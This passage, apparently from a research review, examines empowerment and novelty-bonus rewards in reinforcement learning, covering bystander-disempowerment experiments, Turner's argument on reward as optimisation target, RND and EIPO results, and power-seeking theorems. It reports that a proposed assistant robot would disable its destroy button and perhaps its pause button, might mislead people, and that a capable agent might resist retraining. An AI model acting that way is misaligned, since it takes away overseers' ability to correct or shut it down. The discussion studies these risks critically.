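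People also ask for fewer options, as when a smoker wants someone to lock away the cigarettes. Having them locked away is one of the smoker's possible goals, so the assistant has a reason to make that request work, even though doing so seems to reduce the smoker's power by blocking another possible goal, smoking. Heitzig and Potham also expect their assistant to withhold the means of self-harm if it predicts that the harm would later reduce the person's power by more than withholding them does.

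The assistant would ask for confirmation before carrying out an irreversible order. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) gives a formula for the best number of times to ask. If the person makes a mistake 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of the result by 1%, obeying immediately scores 0.891, asking once scores 0.964, and asking twice scores 0.958.

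### Helping one person at another's expense

Suppose the person the assistant serves is in room 1 of the corridor and a bystander is in room 5. Each has two moves, and neither can get past a box that only the assistant can move.

| Position of the box | User's empowerment | Bystander's empowerment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room 2 | 0 bits | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Room 3 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |
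| Room 4 | 1.58 bits | 0 bits | 1.58 bits |

An assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment puts the box in room 4 and traps the bystander.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested how often this happens on random 5 × 5 grids with boxes, walls, a simulated user and a simulated bystander. They trained one assistant to maximise the user's effective empowerment over three steps and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows how often the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. Each row covers 100 grids.

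| What the assistant can do | Rewarded for user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants blocked the bystander's goal or stood in a narrow gap. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner and the assistant never moved the box. This counts as a loss only because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box by accident.

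The difference is largest in the last row. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes the bystander to stop them. The other assistant has less reason to do this, because its estimate of empowerment already assumes that the bystander moves at random. The comparison may also make this assistant look better than it is, because an assistant acting at random would sometimes freeze the bystander too.

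Rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment would lead it to put the box in room 3, leaving the user with 0.58 bits less empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this reward in 106 layouts where the user-only assistant had disempowered the bystander. The reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and had no significant effect on it in the rest, but users reached significantly fewer goals.

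A sum can also sacrifice someone if another person gains enough. If putting the box in room 4 gave the user access to a thousand rooms, the user would have about 10 bits, and the sum would favour trapping the bystander. Heitzig and Potham instead combine the power $I_h$ of each person $h$ as

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}.$$

With $\xi = 1$, the box in room 3 scores $-\log_2(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12) = 0$. Trapping the bystander always scores below zero, because the bystander alone then contributes 1 to the sum. However, this protects a person's last bit only against gains by one other person. If three people have 1 bit each, taking away one person's bit can raise the score if the other two gain enough. With $\xi = 2$, a person's last bit is protected against gains by up to three others. Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper is purely theoretical, and Yang and colleagues used simulated people, so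 neither shows how such an assistant would treat a group of real people.

### The assistant's own power

Ellis and colleagues warn that training an assistant to empower itself could produce a power-seeking agent, but say their method doesn't pose this risk because it focuses on collaboration. Their argument is reasonable for a program that completes predictable code. It is less reassuring for an assistant that plans ahead, because such an assistant may seek power as a means of helping. For example, it can't give a person more options once it is switched off, so it may resist being switched off.

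Heitzig and Potham find this in their own proposal. They let a robot disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. In most cases, the robot leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button. A working button gives the person one more choice, worth at most about 1 bit, whereas losing a useful robot forever could reduce the person's options by much more. If the robot estimates that it is useful enough, it may disable the pause button too. They still call the robot "corrigible", meaning that it accepts correction from people. That seems too generous, because the robot decides whether people can switch it off.

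They also expect that the robot might gain more power than the people it serves, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. It might mislead people about how others will behave if false beliefs would help people coordinate. They suggest reducing people's dependence on the robot by making it plan as if it might at any time start acting randomly or trying to minimise human power. The robot would then have a reason to leave people able to manage without it.

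## What these rewards leave behind in a trained policy

A policy trained on a novelty bonus is the result of millions of small adjustments, and it may seek something that merely tended to accompany the reward, whereas a perfect maximiser of the bonus would seek novelty by definition.

### Reward as a multiplier

Many of the agents described earlier learned by a *policy-gradient* method. The agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and the algorithm then changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ by

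$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

The gradient is the direction that makes $a$ more likely in $s$, and $\eta$ sets the step size. The reward appears only in the return $G$, which scales the step and determines whether $a$ becomes more or less likely.

Suppose an agent goes through a red door, finds a room it has never seen and gets a bonus of 1. The update makes the agent more likely to go through that door. The update would be the same if the designer had given the 1 for using a red door or for finding a coin on the floor.

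Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that we shouldn't expect trained agents to value reward itself. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in training, then policies that pursue reward, the goal or red objects all earn the same amount, so selecting for reward doesn't favor any of them over the others. Turner also notes that evolution selected people for genetic success without making them want it.

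Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that he agreed to some extent, since learned policies probably aren't purely optimising anything. But training does search for policies that get a lot of reward, and he doubted that they would fall short in the particular ways Turner expected.

The argument also depends on the algorithm. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting it to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment, such as PPO. A commenter on *many arguments for ai x risk are wrong* objects that tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves, maximises reward directly. Turner agrees with some of the commenter's points and accepts that AIXI maximises reward in theory. The argument also doesn't cover the cart-and-pole agent, which pursued empowerment because its program chose each push by comparing the empowerment of different states, or an agent that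 plans its actions by their expected information gain.

Turner now applies the same criticism to his own theorems about keeping options open. In May 2023 he added a note to his post on the pixel-flipping agent, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because reward functions aren't goals and real policies aren't optimal. The theorems still hold for perfect maximisers, but we can't use them to predict what training on a reward will produce.

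### Four ways to train an agent

What a policy can learn to pursue depends partly on the information it receives and how long the bonus lasts. Most of the agents described so far fall into four cases.

**When the bonus fades before training ends**, only the task reward changes the parameters from then on. The final policy can have a goal over states, such as reaching room 5, even though a history-dependent bonus helped train it. But training without the bonus removes old habits only if they reduce task reward. For example, a kitchen robot may have learned to open every cupboard it passes. If opening one takes one step and $\gamma = 0.99$, each cupboard reduces the discounted value of later reward by about 1%, so the pressure to stop is weak. If the robot opens cupboards while waiting for water to boil, there is no pressure to stop.

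**The bonus lasts, but the policy has no memory.** Such a policy responds to the same observation in the same way every time, apart from chance. In the ten-step walk through the corridor, the best move from room 2 was right after step 1 and left after step 7. A policy that sees only the room number can't reliably make both moves, because it can't tell which rooms it has already visited. Any goal it learns must therefore be about states or current observations. If unvisited rooms had dusty floors in training, the policy might learn to head for dust. It would then ignore new rooms in a clean building, and it might keep returning to a room where dust settled again after each visit. The agents that danced with skulls may have learned a feature of this kind.

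Training can still make a series of memoryless policies explore. As a place becomes familiar, the bonus there falls and the updates push the policy elsewhere. The novelty-seeking is a property of the whole training process, and it stops when the designer freezes the parameters. DeepMind (2021) reports a related problem with curiosity-trained robots. A simulated humanoid learned to raise its arms, balance on one foot, sit down and catch itself after leaping backwards, and a robot arm learned to lift a red cube. None of these behaviours lasted, because they kept changing with the curiosity reward, so what the final policy can do depends on when training stops.

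**A policy that sees its visit counts or remembers the episode** can learn a goal that depends on what it has observed so far, such as "visit what I haven't visited". Never Give Up's network has a memory and also receives its latest intrinsic reward, so it could learn to pursue the reward signal itself. SOFE's policies receive the counts directly. When they were given false counts that marked only one square as unvisited, they went to that square, which shows that they followed the counts even when the counts were wrong. If such an agent could edit the counts it sees, a goal about those counts would lead to different actions than a goal of going to new places.

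A policy with memory can learn such goals, but it may not. In the corridor, a policy that walks until it hits a wall and then turns round earns nearly as much reward as one that keeps track of every visit.

**An agent that has a memory and trains in many different worlds** may learn to explore as a means to reward, even if it never receives a bonus. Suppose a prize lies in one of the corridor's five rooms, and its place changes with each episode. The agent starts in room 3 and can see the prize only when they are in the same room. An episode lasts 20 steps, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends in the room with the prize. A good policy tries rooms 4 and 5, comes back through room 3, tries rooms 2 and 1, and stays wherever it finds the prize. It earns 17.2 on average, while an agent that never leaves room 3 earns 4. The policy needs a memory because it has to go right from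 an empty room 4 on the way out and left on the way back.

This agent looks curious, but it explores only to find the prize and stops once it has found it. If each episode lasted only one step, exploring would be no better than staying put, so the agent would have no reason to learn to explore.

A long reply to *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* argues more generally that agents learn to explore if their world is somewhat unpredictable, they can remember and use what they find, and they live long enough to benefit from exploring. The reply cites robot controllers that never trained twice in exactly the same simulated environment. They had to work out within seconds how their limbs behaved, so they could also cope with a real robot.

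The true value of empowerment depends only on the state, so a policy without memory could learn to pursue it. But the policy might again learn a simpler rule, such as "stay away from walls". That rule works just as well in training on the grid, because open cells have more one-step empowerment than cells at a wall. If a later grid had ice in the middle, following the rule would move the agent from a dry cell at a wall, with 2 bits of empowerment, to open ice, with 0.55 bits.

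### A novelty bonus that agents barely maximise

A policy may be bad at earning a bonus even while the bonus is active. Mahankali, Hong and Agrawal tested this in *Does Novelty-Based Exploration Maximize Novelty?* using random network distillation, which rewards errors in copying a fixed random network. They used PPO to train an agent that observed its own coordinates on a small square grid and received no task reward.

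The bonus was an unreliable measure of novelty. It should only fall at a visited state, but in the top left corner it rose from zero after 10 episodes to about 0.2 after 20, when it was the highest on the grid. Making the predictor network much larger didn't prevent such increases. In most of the 13 Atari games examined, the bonus that random play would earn also didn't fall steadily, even though random play always visits the same mix of states.

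The agent was also bad at earning the bonus. At several points in training, Mahankali and colleagues froze the bonus and compared what the current policy earned with what random moves earned.

| Episode | Trained agent | Random moves |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 218.8 | 41.0 |
| 15 | 14.7 | 27.3 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 21.5 |
| 25 | 1.4 | 12.0 |
| 30 | 0.2 | 10.6 |
| 35 | 0.3 | 6.0 |

The comparison was repeated with four different weights on a term that encourages varied actions. Random moves earned more in 19 of the 24 comparisons.

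The agent may still have explored well, but at any one moment its policy was usually not heading for what was most novel. The bonus falls fastest wherever the agent has just been, so a policy that has used up the bonus in one region scores poorly until training redirects it. If training had stopped at episode 20, the designer would have been left with an agent that went where the bonus had been high earlier in training.

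Mahankali and colleagues then asked whether a bonus has to measure novelty. They gave each state a random score from an untrained network and used these scores as the potential in a shaping reward, which they added to the task reward. They periodically replaced the network's last layer with new random weights, which changed all the scores.

The comparison uses the 13 games, chosen because random network distillation clearly beats plain PPO on them. A score of 0 means a method does as well as PPO, and 1 means it does as well as random network distillation.

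| Added reward | Score over 13 games |
|---|---|
| Random scores, shaped and regularly replaced | 0.73 |
| The same, never replaced | 0.37 |
| Random reward for the next state, without shaping | 0.40 |
| Random network distillation, converted to shaping | 0.65 |

The random rewards achieved most of the improvement and beat random network distillation on seven games, but on *Montezuma's Revenge* they achieved only 22% of the improvement. Mahankali and colleagues suspect this is because their random rewards never fade.

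An agent that explores more after training with a novelty bonus may not have learned to value novelty. In these results, agents also explored more with rewards that had nothing to do with novelty, perhaps because changing the reward kept them from settling into one way of playing. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, though, measuring novelty still seems to matter, even when it is measured badly.

### When the bonus gets in the way

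A lasting bonus can also keep a policy from doing its task well. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues call this *intrinsic reward bias*. They built a map with a goal at the top and a corridor at the bottom, where red dots appeared at new random places in each episode. The dots kept looking new, so an agent trained with random network distillation spent its time among them and did worse than an agent trained with only the task reward.

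A designer can reduce the weight of the bonus during training, but no schedule suits every game. In *Carnival*, for instance, the agent benefited from more exploration near the end. Chen and colleagues' method, EIPO, therefore adjusts the weight automatically.

1. EIPO trains two policies. The task policy learns only from the task reward, and the mixed policy learns from
$$(1+\alpha)\, r^{\text{task}} + r^{\text{intrinsic}}.$$
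2. It estimates the task return of each policy, $J_{\text{task}}$ and $J_{\text{mixed}}$.
3. It updates the weight by
$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha + \beta\,(J_{\text{task}} - J_{\text{mixed}}).$$

If the bonus lowers the mixed policy's task return, $J_{\text{mixed}}$, below the task policy's, $\alpha$ rises. For example, if the task policy earns 100, the mixed policy earns 80 and $\beta = 0.01$, then $\alpha$ rises by 0.2. If the mixed policy does better on the task, $\alpha$ falls and the bonus counts for more. This approximately enforces the constraint that the mixed policy earns as much task reward as the best task policy. On the map with the dots, $\alpha$ fell until the agent began to find the goal and rose later.

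Chen and colleagues compared the methods on 61 Atari games. For each method, the table gives the probability that a run beats a run of PPO with only the task reward.

| Method | Probability of beating PPO |
|---|---|
| Random network distillation | 0.49 |
| The same, with normalised task rewards | 0.54 |
| Also with a bonus that fades | 0.57 |
| Also with separate task and mixed policies, but no constraint | 0.51 |
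| EIPO | 0.65 |

Fading the bonus helped, and EIPO's constraint helped more. On the games where random network distillation beats PPO, EIPO's average was slightly higher than the plain bonus's, but the difference was well within the uncertainty. Early results with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module in place of random network distillation were less consistent.

The bias alone is not evidence of a learned preference for novelty, because the agent among the red dots was still receiving a bonus for them. The same behaviour could come from a lasting preference for new things, a preference for red dots, or updates that would soon have redirected the policy if the bonus had stopped. With EIPO, a designer could discard the mixed policy and keep the task policy, whose objective never includes the bonus. But the two policies share image-processing layers and learn from each other's experience, so the bonus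 might still affect the task policy.

### Leaving the first room

Training might produce policies that keep their options open even if none of them values novelty. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), try to extend the earlier theorems from perfect maximisers to training. They call a training process *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if swapping rewards between outcomes can change which set the trained policy ends up in. If the second set has many more outcomes, and enough different swaps lead there, most arrangements of the rewards will produce policies that end up in it.

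The main example is whether a policy leaves the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge* when its reward depends only on what the screen shows after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible outside the room than inside, so most reward functions over final screens favour leaving. But the learning algorithm must also be able to find the way out. DQN, the early agent that scored 0, never finds it, so no choice of rewards can make it leave.

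Now suppose that a better algorithm can explore three more rooms, and that the reward is a weighted sum of the items the agent holds at the end. The first room contains a key, and the other rooms contain a sword. Turner and Tadepalli argue that if the agent stays for the key, the key must have the higher weight, so swapping the two weights will make the agent leave to get the sword. But their list of possible outcomes includes holding both items. If both weights are positive, holding both always earns more reward than holding the key alone, so a perfect maximiser leaves the first room even without the swap.

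Turner and Tadepalli didn't train any agents for this analysis, and they describe parts of it as semi-formal. It concerns rewards for final screens and items, not novelty bonuses. Thorstad's objection to counting permuted rewards still applies, because a designer doesn't choose the reward's weights by shuffling them. A policy's behaviour also might not follow the reward outside training. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge this in a footnote, and only speculate that different rewards would train different internal goals.

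However, their argument suggests that curiosity has an indirect effect. They expect better algorithms to be more retargetable, largely because such algorithms explore better. A reward that an agent never finds can't shape its policy. A novelty bonus helps the agent find rewards in distant rooms, and the task reward can then train it to stay alive, save keys and reach those rooms. The trained agent would keep its options open as a means to the task, even if the bonus had fallen to zero.

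### Whether advanced AI would keep a drive to explore

Researchers disagree about whether a very capable AI would value curiosity. Nate Soares distinguishes three meanings of the word: something we enjoy for its own sake, a drive that evolution gave us, and a set of behaviours that help us understand the world. An AI pursuing difficult goals needs the behaviours, but it could have them without the enjoyment or the drive.

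Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, expects designers to put a curiosity term into the reward because agents will need it early in training. He thinks the term makes an AI more dangerous. If a house is on fire, he doesn't want the AI to be torn between saving the person inside and finding out how people behave when they burn. Once the AI is capable enough, he thinks designers could plausibly switch the term off without making it less capable. People read extremely boring books when they need the information, and an AI could likewise investigate things because it needs the information. He compares the opposite view to insisting that a chess program needs an innate drive to protect its queen, even though AlphaZero learned to protect its queen because losing it usually loses games.

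Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, considers drives for curiosity and empowerment nearly unavoidable. The real world doesn't provide a score as Atari games do, so an agent needs some other signal to learn from. Knowledge and control help with almost any long-term goal, which he sees as a reason one general drive can support learning many skills. He also says such drives are completely unsafe on their own, and that designers should use them alongside other motives to get learning started, not as the final goal.

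Cannell and Byrnes both expect curiosity to be part of the training reward, and both consider it dangerous as the only motive. They disagree about empowerment. Byrnes doesn't think designers need to reward it separately, because a curious agent can work out that control is useful. He also doubts that curiosity alone would lead an AI to learn about people. The AI could satisfy its curiosity with endless patterns from a simple computer program, so he would add a drive to pay attention to humans.

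The long reply to Soares questions whether curiosity is needed at all. A kitten has to play because it can't inherit an adult cat's skills, but a designer can copy a trained network into a new robot in seconds. The designer could also explore with a fleet of robots, giving each one a different theory of the world to act on until it succeeded or was destroyed. The fleet would learn a lot without any single robot being curious. Another reply argues that curiosity drives are likely by default, because they let an agent improve through free play long before it can plan its investigations.

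Soares is right that an agent can explore usefully without valuing exploration, as the agent looking for the prize shows. But it doesn't follow that training will produce an agent like that. Byrnes and Cannell give good reasons to expect curiosity in the reward, but that doesn't mean the trained policy will value novelty. This matters for Byrnes's proposal to switch off the curiosity term. In an agent that keeps learning, switching it off would stop further updates towards novelty, but would not by itself remove a goal the agent had already learned. A capable agent with such a goal might try to prevent any training that would remove it.

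### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to test directly what curiosity-trained agents pursue once the bonus is gone. *Minding Motivation* (2025) describes the effects of intrinsic rewards on agents' behaviour as "largely unknown", because the leading studies measure only reward over time. The false-count test on SOFE comes closer, but it shows what the policies responded to, not whether they valued it for its own sake. Without further training, some agents trained only on curiosity explore buildings they have never seen, but they might be looking for either unfamiliar rooms or doorways. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that language models mostly scored higher after training that began with an unrewarded phase, but it used no curiosity bonus and didn't test for goals.

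A direct test would have to separate things that coincide in training. Suppose each training building has one prize, which gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends in its room, and the agent also gets a novelty bonus. Doors to unvisited rooms are red and turn grey once the agent goes through. Researchers then freeze the policy, remove the bonus and put the agent in buildings where the door colours are random. The table shows what different policies would do.

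| What the policy learned | Choice between a familiar room behind a red door and a new room behind a grey one | After finding the prize |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed pattern of turns | Follows the pattern | Follows the pattern |
| To go through red doors | Red door | Leaves if it sees a red door |
| To visit new rooms for their own sake | Grey door | Leaves for new rooms |
| To explore until it finds the prize | Grey door, if it hasn't found the prize | Stays |

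The agent would need enough experience to learn that there is never a second prize. Otherwise, it might leave the first prize to look for another, and the researchers would mistake this for a preference for novelty.

The researchers should repeat the test with agents from all four kinds of training, and compare them with agents trained only on the task reward and agents trained on random rewards. They could then train each agent further without the bonus and see how long any preference for new rooms lasts. To test whether the agents also keep their options open, they could add a choice between two equally new rooms, one with a door that locks behind the agent.
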